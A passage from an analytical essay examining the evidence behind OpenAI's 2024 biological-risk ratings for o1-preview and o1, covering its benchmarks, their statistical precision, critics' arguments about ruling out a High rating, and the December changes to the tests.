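The study closest to an uplift trial was OpenAI's "expert probing". Six biology experts spent a week answering long-form questions with help from the pre-mitigation o1-preview. They could hold extended conversations with it, as a real user would, and had much longer than the five hours allowed in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial.

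In its table of tests, OpenAI described the purpose of this one as finding out how well experts do on the questions "with model assistance vs. without". The results contain no such comparison. OpenAI did not give any scores for the six experts' answers, with or without the model, and reported only what they said in a survey afterwards:

- All six found the model significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, and said that it sped up their searches.
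- Two said that it was significantly helpful in providing information they wouldn't have found online.
- Two said that it helped to organise results and explained technical protocols in more detail for a layperson.

The experts also complained that the model often invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions. But they found that its answers consistently matched what they already knew and that it adapted protocols well to new conditions.

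These are useful observations from people who spent a long time with the model, and six out of six is a fairly strong result even for so few people. If only 60% of such experts would find the model helpful, the chance of all six saying so would be less than 5%. But people can feel that a model helped even if their answers didn't improve, and these experts could not know what they would have found online in the same week without it. The claim about speed is particularly hard to interpret, because OpenAI had timed people in January and found that GPT-4 didn't save them any time. Perhaps o1-preview did, or perhaps the experts with GPT-4 would also have said that it was faster.

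OpenAI already had rubrics for the questions and graded answers from experts who used only the internet. For a better comparison, it could have graded the six experts' answers in the same way and published both sets of scores. This would have measured what people produced, although it would not have been a randomised trial, since the two groups worked at different times and possibly under different rules. The small sample would also have limited the comparison. By the formula used above for the GPT-4 trial, the smallest effect that two groups of six can reliably detect is about 1.4 standard deviations, twice the smallest that two groups of 25 can detect.

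In December, six experts spent a week with o1. OpenAI again described the test as a comparison with and without the model, and again reported only the experts' impressions.

### The evidence that o1-preview does not enable novices

For the finding about non-experts, OpenAI used three multiple-choice tests. It scored all three by consensus@32, taking the most common answer over 32 attempts instead of the ten it had used for GPT-4o. The scores for each version of each model were:

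| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini before mitigations | o1-mini after mitigations | o1-preview before mitigations | o1-preview after mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | 57.4% | 63.9% | 67.6% | 74.5% | 73.1% |
| Cloning Scenarios (33 questions) | 39.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

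The post-mitigation o1-preview in the table is a near-final version. The final model scored 81% on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI did not give its scores on the other two tests. Safety training made little difference to o1-preview's scores, so refusals can't explain much about them.

ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios are two parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of nearly 2,000 questions about practical research tasks. Righetti noted in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* that FutureHouse, a research organisation, created LAB-Bench to measure how well models could assist working biologists, not to assess weapons risk.

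Each ProtocolQA question starts from a common published laboratory protocol into which the question writers have put a serious error. The question describes the result of following the faulty protocol, and the model has to choose the change that would fix it. This reasonably imitates one thing a good mentor does, since a novice whose experiment has failed could describe what happened and ask what went wrong.

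But the questions leave out most of what makes this hard in practice. In the test, someone has already noticed that the experiment failed and described the failure accurately, whereas a novice may not recognise a bad result or may describe the wrong symptom. The fault is also always in the written protocol, though a novice is at least as likely to have made a mistake while following a sound one. And because the questions are multiple choice, the model can sometimes eliminate the wrong answers without knowing the right one.

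The US and British AI safety institutes found some evidence of how much answer choices help when they examined o1 in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI (2024), *Joint Pre-Deployment Test*). The US institute removed the choices from five groups of questions about DNA and protein sequences in another part of LAB-Bench. Without them, o1 and the other models generally did worse on four of the five groups, though the grading was strict and many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one. Models may well do worse on ProtocolQA without answer choices too. OpenAI removed the choices from the 108 questions for its own December tests.

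Cloning Scenarios tests planning in molecular cloning, in which scientists cut, copy and join pieces of DNA. Each question is about a multi-step workflow, and is difficult because a mistake at any step carries through to the end. People normally solve such problems with specialised software. The human experts in the LAB-Bench study could use it, but the models in OpenAI's test could not. A low score could therefore mean that the model doesn't understand cloning, or that it can't keep track of long DNA sequences unaided.

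US AISI and UK AISI found that giving o1 software for handling DNA changed its accuracy on these questions only marginally. But with the software and a majority vote over 20 attempts, o1 matched human experts. o1 is a later model than o1-preview, so o1-preview might not have done the same, but the result does show that the score depends on the set-up as well as the model. The test also involves no physical work, and some routes to a biological weapon may not require cloning, so failing it is only indirect evidence that a model couldn't help a novice.

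OpenAI created the third test with Gryphon, and its questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. The questions on tacit knowledge are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, because finding the answer would require knowing the right people or tracking down whoever wrote a paper, and those on troubleshooting are meant to be obscure to anyone who has not tried the protocol. The test is therefore closer than the LAB-Bench questions to what OpenAI wanted to know, but the questions are not public, so outsiders can't check how well they fit this description. Even a model that knows what experienced people say about a procedure may be unable to teach a beginner to do it.

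In September, OpenAI did not publish a human score for any of the three tests. Righetti soon argued that without human scores for comparison, o1-preview's results could not establish that it had failed the tests. OpenAI added expert baselines in December.

### The computer tasks

In the last group of tests, on automation, OpenAI gave models access to a computer and three tasks that a laboratory assistant might do, such as placing an order. Each model had ten attempts at each task. Some models used a web-browsing system built by Ranger, a software-testing company.

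Most scores were zero, and OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate such work. The exceptions suggest the failures had little to do with biology. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, did best overall. The post-mitigation o1-preview succeeded every time on one task, while the pre-mitigation version never did. Safety training should not teach a model any biology, so the difference probably came from how well each version followed instructions or used the tools. If so, the zeros are weak evidence of what the models could do with a better setup.

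These tasks are also more relevant to Critical, which includes models that could carry out the whole process by themselves, than to High. A novice can place orders without a model's help.

### What outside scientists thought

OpenAI also invited outside scientists to try the models on ordinary scientific tasks. According to a summary in an appendix to the card, o1-preview was significantly better than existing models at proposing and explaining biological protocols that are "plausible, thorough, and comprehensive enough for novices". OpenAI did not discuss this remark alongside the biological risk rating, although it is one of the card's few pieces of evidence about novices.

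The remark concerned laboratory biology in general, and a novice who can follow a protocol on paper may still get it wrong in the lab. The scientists also found faults that would matter most to a novice. The model's chemistry protocols were plausible but left out serious hazards that an experienced chemist would notice and a beginner might miss. The model could not design DNA constructs without software and failed at basic parts of the task.

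Specialists in international security separately helped write prompts about planning real attacks, to test whether the models would help lone actors, groups or states. According to OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini either refused the most serious requests or did not answer them well enough to indicate uplift. Because the models could refuse, the result partly reflects their safeguards and doesn't show what the pre-mitigation versions would have done.

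### How precise the scores are

A test with few questions gives a rough estimate of a model's ability, because a different selection of equally good questions would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin is about 7 percentage points for the final o1-preview's score of 81% on 108 ProtocolQA questions, so its true ability could be anywhere from 74% to 88%. The margin is about 17 points for the score of 39.4% on 33 cloning questions, which gives a range of 23% to 56%. The bottom of that range is barely above the 20% or so expected from guessing. US AISI and UK AISI thought three parts of LAB-Bench might be particularly relevant to biological risk. OpenAI used two of them but not the largest, which has 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences. A score of 40% on a test of that size has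 a margin of about 4 points.

The small number of questions also helps to explain why four of the five cloning scores were exactly 39.4%. Righetti wondered in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* whether something was wrong with the measurement. With 33 questions, each answer is worth about 3 percentage points, so relatively few scores are possible. Four models got 13 questions right, and the fifth got 12.

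The five models all answered the same 33 questions, which makes ties more likely. If five equally able models had each answered a fresh set of questions, at least four of them would tie less than 1% of the time. But some of the shared questions were presumably easy for all the models and others too hard for any, so only the remaining questions could separate the models. If there were just four such questions, and each model had an even chance of answering each one correctly, at least four of the five would tie about 10% of the time. Taking a consensus of 32 attempts also removes much of the randomness in each model's answers. The ties are therefore a reason to doubt that this test could detect modest differences between models, but not much of a reason to suspect an error.

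OpenAI described the pre-mitigation o1-preview as "non-trivially outperforming" GPT-4o on the Gryphon test, where it scored 2.4 points higher. OpenAI did not state how many questions the test had, so nobody outside the company can calculate the margin of error. If it had 100 questions, the margin of error on each score would be about 9 points.

### A test that did not separate Low from Medium

The August results make that difference even less convincing. OpenAI reported that month that GPT-4o scored 69% on its tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting questions. In September, o1-preview scored 69% before mitigations and 67% after them, but OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low and o1-preview Medium.

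The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because OpenAI used a consensus of 10 attempts in August and 32 in September. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 40%. If ties are broken at random, the consensus will be right about 73% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% with 32. If the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, extra attempts make the consensus more likely to be wrong. Going from 10 to 32 attempts helps on some questions and hurts on others, so the effect on the total may be small. GPT-4o's score fell from 69% to 66.7%. OpenAI didn't say whether the change in scoring was the reason, or whether it had also changed the questions or the version of the model.

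The test did not distinguish the Low model from the Medium one, however one adjusts for this. That is not necessarily a flaw if the test was meant to detect a High model, since both models were supposed to be below High. But OpenAI would then have needed to give a reference point for High, such as the score at which a model's tacit knowledge would begin to make up for a novice's inexperience, and it did not.

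Cloning Scenarios also showed no clear difference between the two models. Only ProtocolQA showed one, with o1-preview scoring 16 or 17 points higher than GPT-4o even before the final improvements. This is some evidence of progress in the kind of help a novice would need. OpenAI acknowledged that both o1 models "meaningfully outperformed" GPT-4o on this test, but did not explain how it weighed this against its finding that the models could not replace laboratory skills.

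### How the committee reached the rating

No single test decided the rating, so it depended on how OpenAI combined the results. The Preparedness team used "indicators", which matched particular test results to possible risk levels. If a result reached an indicator's threshold, or seemed to be getting close, the Safety Advisory Group examined the data more carefully before deciding whether the model had reached that risk level.

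There are good reasons for such a system. A fixed cut-off at, say, 80% would separate scores of 79% and 81%, although a single test can't reliably tell them apart. A committee can also consider what a score leaves out, such as a badly designed question set or a worrying comment from an expert. But outsiders can't check the decision unless they know what would have changed it. OpenAI did not publish the cut-off scores for any of the biology tests or say which indicators o1-preview had reached, so readers of the card can't tell whether a ProtocolQA score of 90%, instead of the actual 81%, would still have been compatible with Medium.

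The advisory group rated o1-preview and o1-mini Medium before mitigations and kept the rating at Medium afterwards "to err on the side of caution", giving OpenAI no credit for training the models to refuse dangerous requests. This caution about the safeguards did not affect the release, but caution about whether the models were Medium or High could have delayed it.

The models also kept improving while OpenAI was testing them. On ProtocolQA, one of the most relevant tests, the nearly finished o1-preview got 73% and the final one 81%, or about eight more of the 108 questions. When the final model did better on a software engineering test, OpenAI noted that this did not change its classification, but it did not say the same about ProtocolQA. In December it again ran these tests on a nearly finished model. The web version of that month's card (OpenAI (2024)) describes the later changes to o1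 as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. That may have been true of o1, but o1-preview's ProtocolQA score had risen 8 points between the nearly finished version and the release.

In the December card, OpenAI also warned that its results "should still be seen as a lower bound" on the risk, because better prompts, further training or months of use might reveal abilities that its tests had missed. A lower bound is enough to support the finding about experts, since a model useful enough to reach Medium in a limited test will be at least as useful to someone who gets more out of it. But OpenAI needed an upper bound to support the finding about non-experts, because that finding is a claim about what the models *cannot* do.

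OpenAI's stated reason for that finding does not depend on the test scores. It wrote that creating a threat takes hands-on skills "that the models cannot replace". In one sense this is true of any chatbot, since it can't do physical work. If that were enough to rule out a High rating, even a perfect score would make no difference, and there would have been little point in testing the model. But the framework defines High by what a person with basic training can do with the model's help, and that person can do the physical work. The rating should therefore depend on whether the model can coach people well enough for them to acquire the necessary skills, or simplify the work so that they need fewer. The written tests are relevant to this, but they can't settle it without some evidence of how much the model's answers help people succeed in a laboratory.

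### The laboratory study with Los Alamos

OpenAI knew it needed such evidence. In the card, it described ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios as "an early indicator of success with key wet lab tasks" and said it was developing full wet-lab evaluations with the Bioscience Division of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

The two organisations had announced the project on 10 July, two months before o1-preview was released. OpenAI (2024) said that experts and novices would carry out a safe protocol of standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, and deal with any problems. The researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved participants' accuracy and their chances of completing the tasks. The tasks were still proxies for more dangerous work, but people would do them with real samples.

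OpenAI said its earlier written tasks "do not fully capture the skills required" for lab work. Its example was a common method of chemical analysis, which is easy to name and even to describe step by step, but much harder to perform correctly. The study would also cover help that written tests leave out. For example, a novice could point a camera at the equipment and ask GPT-4o aloud what was wrong, without knowing the technical terms.

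The study might not have settled o1-preview's rating even if it had finished in time. It was about GPT-4o, and o1-preview could not process images, so o1-preview's coaching would have been more limited in that respect, though probably better reasoned. It's also unclear whether novices would have taken part. OpenAI mentioned both experts and novices, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), in its announcement the same day, wrote only of assessing experts. A study of experts alone would have provided little evidence about the novice route to High, although Los Alamos pointed out that nobody had yet assessed how such models might lower the barrier for non-experts.

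OpenAI released o1-preview without any results from this work. In December, US AISI gave o1 its own written tests and reached a more guarded conclusion than OpenAI had. Without data from human uplift studies in a laboratory, it remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology would translate into real-world risks. Its joint report with UK AISI recommended such studies as a better guide to what a model would do in practice.

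## Autumn 2024: the argument that the tests could not rule out High

In October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview, Luca Righetti published *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. He argued that OpenAI's results did not rule out a High rating for the model. He wrote that he could not tell whether the model was High, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either".

Righetti worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had funded LAB-Bench, the source of two of the three tests he was writing about, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. He disclosed this connection and wrote in a personal capacity. This particular conflict of interest doesn't count for much against him, because it might be expected to bias him in favour of the benchmarks, and he argued that they could not support the conclusion OpenAI drew from them. He also credited OpenAI's Preparedness team with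 publishing enough for an outsider to check, which he thought most other companies did not do.

### When failing a test is reassuring

OpenAI's case that o1-preview was below High on the novice route was a *rule-out inference*, the argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it fails a test that is easier than the dangerous task. For example, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. But the inference fails if the test is hard in ways the dangerous task isn't, since many Channel swimmers would do badly in a butterfly sprint. It also fails if the model passes the test, because someone who can swim one length might be able to swim the Channel.

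Righetti therefore asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and whether o1-preview clearly failed it. A test supports "not High" only if both are true.

An example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being High before any testing, and a model below High fails the test 70% of the time. The table compares a test that High models rarely fail with one they fail half the time.

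| | High models fail 10% of the time | High models fail 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is High if it fails | 3% | 15% |
| Chance that the model is High if it passes | 43% | 29% |

These figures come from counting the failures among 1,000 such models, of which 200 would be High and 800 would not. With the first test, 20 of the High models and 560 of the others would fail, so 20 of the 580 failures (3%) would be High. With the second test, 100 of the High models and the same 560 others would fail, so 100 of the 660 failures (15%) would be High.

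The first test is clearly easier than the dangerous task, so nearly every High model passes it and a failure is very reassuring. A failure on the second test barely lowers the chance that the model is High. More tests of the second kind would help somewhat. If a model failed three of them and the results were independent, that chance would fall from 20% to about 8%. But tests of similar skills tend to share blind spots, so the real reduction would be smaller.

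A pass on the first test more than doubles the chance that the model is High, though the model is still probably below High. OpenAI would not have had to rate a model High because it passed. But High models pass such a test more often than other models do, so a pass can't be evidence against High, and OpenAI would have needed some other reason to think the model was below High.

Ho and Berg (2025) later described the same asymmetry in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. They found that a poor score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is "highly ambiguous". They thanked Righetti for feedback on their draft, so their view isn't wholly independent of his.

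### How the three tests did

| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | o1-preview's score | Experts' score | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Probably | 81% | About 79% | No |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Hard to know, as the questions are secret | 69% before mitigations | Not published at the time | Unknown |
| Cloning Scenarios | No | 39% before mitigations | About 60% | It did worse than experts, but without their software |

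ProtocolQA meets the first condition best. Righetti thought it captured some of the tinkering that makes laboratory work hard but was still at the easier end, mainly because it is multiple choice. A model that clearly failed it would probably be little help to a novice whose experiment had gone wrong.

But o1-preview didn't fail. FutureHouse, which created the test, had found that human experts with internet access scored about 79%, a figure OpenAI did not mention in its card. The test had only 108 questions, so the final model's 81% doesn't show that it was better than the experts, and the gap between their score and the near-final version's 73% could be due to chance. It is unclear whether o1-preview also had internet access.

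This change happened quickly. Righetti's earlier essay, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, published on 20 August 2024, used the same kind of test as an example of one that models failed, and asked readers to suppose that a model passed it "next year". OpenAI released o1-preview 23 days later. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* pointed out that FutureHouse had published LAB-Bench only that July, and warned that such rapid progress could upend the way companies argue that their models are safe.

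Ho and Berg doubted ProtocolQA for a different reason. Its planted errors may not resemble the mistakes people really make, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. If they are right, o1-preview's high score is less alarming than it looks. A low score would also have been less reassuring, because a model could be useful to a novice without doing well on this test.

The Gryphon test's main problem is the second condition. Righetti thought that a clear failure could be decent evidence, since the questions plausibly covered details that someone making a weapon would need. But there was no expert score to compare with o1-preview's 69%, even though OpenAI had said the test was meant to find out whether models could "answer as well as experts".

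Righetti gave two reasons to doubt that experts would get nearly everything right, both from well-known question sets. In one set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% had answers that were uncontroversially correct. In the virology part of another, only 43% of the questions were free of errors. If a quarter of the Gryphon answer key were wrong, an expert who knew every answer would score only about 75%, and o1-preview's 69% would be close to the best possible score.

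OpenAI reported a single average score, which may also hide variation within the test. Righetti pointed out that a model could score 66% overall by getting about 90% of the questions right for one biological agent and 40% for another. Such a gap would matter because an attacker needs only one working route.

Cloning Scenarios is the only one of the three tests on which o1-preview clearly trailed the experts, but a low score on it is weak evidence that a model is below High, because a High model might well fail it. The experts typically took between 10 minutes and an hour per question, using specialised software, and still got only 60% right. A model could easily fail questions that hard and still be a good laboratory coach. A threat may also require simpler cloning than the test does, or none.

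Righetti acknowledged that FutureHouse thought its experts could have scored higher if they had tried harder, so the true gap between them and o1-preview might be wider than 20 points. A wider gap would make it clearer that o1-preview fell short of the experts, but it would not make the test more relevant.

So o1-preview passed the test that was probably easy enough, and the test it failed was not clearly easier than the dangerous task. OpenAI had not published the figure that would have settled the matter for the third test.

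### Whether a better set-up would have raised the scores

A High model is also more likely to fail a test if the testers don't bring out its full capabilities, just as it is if they choose a test that is too hard.

Human experts solve a cloning problem by breaking it into smaller ones, whereas o1-preview had to answer in one go. A novice at home could take the problem to the model piece by piece, or ask it how to use the software. Righetti's best example came from OpenAI's own data. In the August trial, novices had done much better with GPT-4o's help than with the internet, but in September's chart of long-form biology questions, GPT-4o working alone scored close to zero. If the questions and the marking were the same, the novice and the model together did far better than either did alone, and a test of the model alone would have shown almost none of its usefulness. OpenAI may have changed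 one or both between the two reports, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a clearer example from computer security. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

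There was some evidence that o1-preview's cloning score would not jump like this. Righetti reported that a pilot study published by the US AI Safety Institute that October had tested o1-preview and other models with software for handling DNA, and found "no clear effect" on their cloning scores. He still suspected there was room for improvement, because some older models had done better than o1-preview, including one that scored about 50%. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a difference of 11 percentage points on a 33-question test could easily be luck.

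Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that tests of this kind can never set an upper bound on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to know that they have brought out its full ability. Taken literally, this would make such tests worthless for ruling anything out, but they made an important exception for misuse by people. In that case, a company needs to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, and it can probably outperform amateurs at that, especially with access to versions of the model that don't refuse.

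This helps OpenAI's case, since the novice route is about amateurs. But Righetti noted that it can take months after a release to learn how to get the best from a model, and by then amateurs can copy the tricks that experienced users have shared. One remedy is to forecast the improvement. Anthropic had estimated a 30% chance that its Claude 3 model would cross an early-warning threshold within three months as techniques improved. OpenAI published no comparable estimate for o1-preview.

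### A second troubleshooting test

Righetti's essay also mentioned BioLP-bench, another test of how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI did not report results on it, but the test's developer had found that o1-preview scored 36%, compared with 17% for GPT-4o and an estimated 38% for human experts. o1-preview roughly matched people with training on this test too, so its ProtocolQA score was probably not a fluke.

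In a discussion of the essay, however, BioLP-bench's author questioned whether either test measured what it was supposed to. GPT-4o and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly tied on ProtocolQA, at 53% and 48%, but had scored 17% and 7% on BioLP-bench. Nobody knew why two tests of supposedly the same skill gave quite different results for the same two models.

Righetti replied that the results are more consistent when the models are compared with people. Experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, while o1-preview scored 81% and 36%. He took this to mean that BioLP-bench is about twice as hard for everyone. He would have been more worried if o1-preview had matched the experts on one test but not the other. BioLP-bench's author accepted that the o1-preview results were consistent, but wasn't sure that the two groups of experts were comparable, because BioLP-bench had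 used graduate students to save money, while the LAB-Bench experts were scientists with doctorates.

Both of them have a point. Part of the disagreement may be noise, because a 5-point gap on 108 questions is well within the margin of error. Guessing also raises low scores on a multiple-choice test, which makes weak models look more alike. Still, the exchange shows how little anyone knew about the chance that a High model would fail, which a rule-out inference depends on. If two similar tests can rank models differently, a failure on one could reflect a quirk of its questions.

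### "Hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace"

OpenAI's other argument, that the models "cannot replace" hands-on skills, did not rely on the scores. But replacing a skill is different from giving the "meaningfully improved assistance" in the definition of High.

To be rated High, a model only has to be a good enough instructor. Learner drivers have to practise steering, braking and using the clutch, and no explanation can substitute for that practice, but most still pass sooner with an instructor than without one. An instructor who took the wheel would be replacing the learner, which is closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical.

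A better version of OpenAI's argument, though, rests on two assumptions. The first is that novices fail almost entirely because they lack physical skill, which Ho and Berg call *somatic* tacit knowledge. A novice with perfect instructions may still contaminate every sample. The second is that the instructions were already easy to find, as OpenAI was surprised to discover during the GPT-4 trial. If both are true, a model's answers could go from mediocre to flawless without any more novices succeeding, because a lack of good instructions wasn't what stopped them.

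Whether this argument works depends on how hard the physical work is. To use invented numbers again, a novice might have a 20% chance of putting together a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying out a sound plan successfully, which makes the chance of doing both 0.2%. If a model raises the first figure to 60% and leaves the second alone, the overall chance rises to 0.6%. That is still so small that someone who cares about the absolute risk from one novice may reasonably call it limited, but it has tripled, which matters if many people try. Better planning makes no difference only if the second figure is zero or very near it.

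The model may also raise the second figure. If its guidance increased the novice's chance of carrying out the plan from 1% to 5%, the overall chance would be 3%, or 15 times the original. The model can't do the lab work, but the novice could learn from it what to practise first, which results suggest contamination and when to start again. The Los Alamos study was the kind of research that could have measured how much this helps.

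Ho and Berg thought that sceptics overstated the physical barrier. In their reading of the virologists, somatic knowledge was one important obstacle among several, not the central one, and not all tacit knowledge is physical. They took the need for a laboratory more seriously. Virologists had described suitable facilities as expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but many people already have access to a laboratory through their work or studies. OpenAI's definition of High specifies a person's training but not their access to equipment, so it leaves open whether the concern is a student with a university lab bench or someone starting in a garage.

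The physical argument is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's use of ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios as early indicators of success in the laboratory. If the tests were good indicators, an expert-level score on ProtocolQA was a reason to worry. But if hands-on skill mattered so much that the score was irrelevant, the tests did not indicate laboratory success, and the finding about novices rested on a general belief about biology.

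### The case for harder tests

Righetti had anticipated this problem in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, which describes an imaginary chief executive who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous. The model does well on difficult biology questions, but critics object that knowing facts isn't the same as designing an experiment, so the company tests troubleshooting. When a model passes that test, the critics object that a novice wouldn't know what to ask. The company then finds that the model helps people with exercises in a real laboratory, and the critics object that the exercises were too easy.

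Each objection is reasonable, but together they mean that no result ever justifies an expensive precaution. Righetti thought models might match experts on all existing tests as early as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. He wanted companies to agree in advance on a test so realistic that a pass would persuade nearly everyone.

He suggested the months-long virus-making trial described earlier. The novices would have to do everything themselves, from choosing a method to learning the techniques, and a large cash prize would give them a reason to persist. To keep the trial safe, he proposed using a virus known to be defective, an expert who could step in, and a separate trusted team for the most dangerous steps.

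If most people in such a trial succeeded with only the internet, the result would be frightening, but the model would not be the cause and putting safeguards on it would achieve little. The results of a three-month trial of o1-preview would also have arrived after the model had been superseded, because OpenAI released the full o1 less than three months after o1-preview.

That December, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, published a proposal that partly addresses the problem of speed. It called for "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Companies would not need to run one for every model, because they could design cheaper tests such that failing one would be strong evidence that the model would fail the limit eval too. In terms of the invented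 numbers above, occasional limit evals could show whether a High model fails the cheaper test 10% of the time or 50%. OpenAI had no such trial to calibrate the cheaper tests it ran on o1-preview.

### The opposite criticism

Righetti thought OpenAI had not shown that o1-preview was safe enough for its rating, but other researchers thought there was no good evidence that such models were dangerous. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They found the studies immature, often speculative and not transparent enough, and concluded that current language models did not pose an immediate risk.

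Their main complaint was that researchers had concentrated on information. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment, skilled people and money, so a study that looks only at planning can't show how much a model changes the chance of success. They wanted studies to cover the whole process and to compare models with the tools people already have. They also noted that AI safety papers rarely cited the older research on managing biological risks, much of which deals with tacit knowledge.

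Peppin and colleagues found very few empirical studies of whether a model can help with laboratory work, the question that divides Medium from High. One of those they cited was OpenAI's o1 card. They repeated its conclusion about skills that the models "cannot replace" but did not examine the tests behind it. They held evidence that models are dangerous to a high standard, but they accepted this claim of safety, which also rested on weak evidence. Their table of barriers, adapted from a 2018 report by the US National Academies, rates the barriers to entry as high for some kinds of pathogen but only medium for others, which suggests that physical difficulty varies.

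Much of this is compatible with what Righetti wrote. He and Peppin and colleagues all thought that the existing tests were poor and that researchers should measure what happens in real laboratories. They differed on what to believe in the meantime. Someone who finds AI-assisted bioterrorism implausible might start with a 1% chance that a model like o1-preview is High, instead of the 20% used above. Even if the model passed the better of the two imaginary tests, the chance would rise only to about 3%. That person could sensibly rate the model Medium, but mainly because of what they believed before the test.

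That position is defensible, and OpenAI could have written that its tests were inconclusive and that it considered a High model unlikely on other grounds. Righetti would then have objected to those grounds. Instead, OpenAI stated as a finding of its evaluations that the models do not enable non-experts.

Peppin and colleagues placed the burden of proof on anyone claiming an increase in risk, quoting Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This argument has some force for a government deciding whether to restrict a whole technology, because restrictions would hamper many people who mean no harm. But OpenAI had promised to withhold a High model until it had safeguards, and such a promise offers little protection if a lack of evidence counts as a reason to release. Peppin and colleagues also warned against reading their review as a dismissal of the risk, and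 thought future models might cause harm.

### Other critics and OpenAI's response

OpenAI published its system card for the full o1 in December. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had run many of the tests on an earlier version of the model than the one it released, and that the scores looked too low to reflect what o1 could do. Like Barnett and Thiergart, he also objected that such tests set only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. He would have been surprised if o1 had been High, but he worried that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a future High model as Medium.

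OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Righetti's essay. Mowshowitz sent the company a draft of his article on 11 December and asked which version of o1 each test had used, but had received no substantive answer two days later. The closest thing to a response came from an OpenAI employee who posts on social media as "roon". He confirmed that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier version, which was worse at following instructions, and said that the released model was better "in every meaningful way". Mowshowitz also quotes an explanation from the same exchange that the tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what they can do. An underperforming version is unsuitable for that purpose because it is more likely to fail the tests, whether or not the released model is dangerous.

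## December 2024: o1 gets harder tests and expert baselines

OpenAI released the full o1 model on 5 December 2024, twelve weeks after o1-preview, with a new system card. It again rated the model Medium and argued that non-experts could not use it to create a threat, repeating word for word that this takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It still had not run a controlled trial comparing people with and without the model. But it had changed many of the tests, and for the first time it published human experts' scores next to some of the models' scores.

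### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI dropped Cloning Scenarios, the small test of DNA workflows on which nearly every model had scored 39.4%. It kept the 108 ProtocolQA questions but removed the answer choices. It added three question sets and an exercise in which outside specialists looked for help with novel threats. The biological section no longer mentioned the laboratory study that OpenAI had said in September it was developing with Los Alamos.

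Some of these changes match Righetti's complaints in October that there were no expert scores, that the best test was multiple choice, and that OpenAI had not reported results on BioLP-bench. OpenAI did not say in the card that it was responding to him or anyone else, and it may have already started the work, since recruiting scientists to sit a test takes time. The only reason it gave for removing the answer choices was that this made ProtocolQA "harder and more realistic".

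OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards by filtering sensitive material out of the training data, writing new refusal policies and monitoring users more closely. Its framework did not require this for a model rated Medium, but the company said it wanted to be prepared before its models reached High.

### The new scores

The table shows the five question sets that relate most directly to laboratory skill and tacit knowledge. The web version of OpenAI's card gives the scoring method for each. "Single attempt" means a model answers each question once, and consensus@32 takes its most common answer over 32 attempts.

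| Test | Format | Scoring | o1's result | Experts' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions | Single attempt | Below 42%, and 8 points above GPT-4o | Median 42%, consensus 57% |
| BioLP-bench | Short-answer questions | Single attempt | 33–34% (o1-preview: 36%) | Average 38.4% |
| SecureBio virology | 350 multiple-choice questions | Consensus@32 | 59%, and 18 points above GPT-4o | None in the card |
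| Open-ended tacit knowledge | 50 questions | Single attempt | At least 11 points above GPT-4o | None in the card |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Consensus@32 | Between 57% and 80% | Median 57%, consensus 80% |

The median is the score of the expert in the middle of the group. The consensus is the score the experts would get if they pooled their answers and submitted the one they agreed on. It is usually higher than the median, because people who know the answer agree, while those who don't tend to make different mistakes. OpenAI did not explain in the card how it formed a consensus from answers that 19 people wrote in their own words.

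OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of o1. It noted elsewhere in the card that the o1-preview results now came from the final, released version of that model. This difference may partly explain why o1 did no better than o1-preview on ProtocolQA and slightly worse on BioLP-bench.

### ProtocolQA without answer choices

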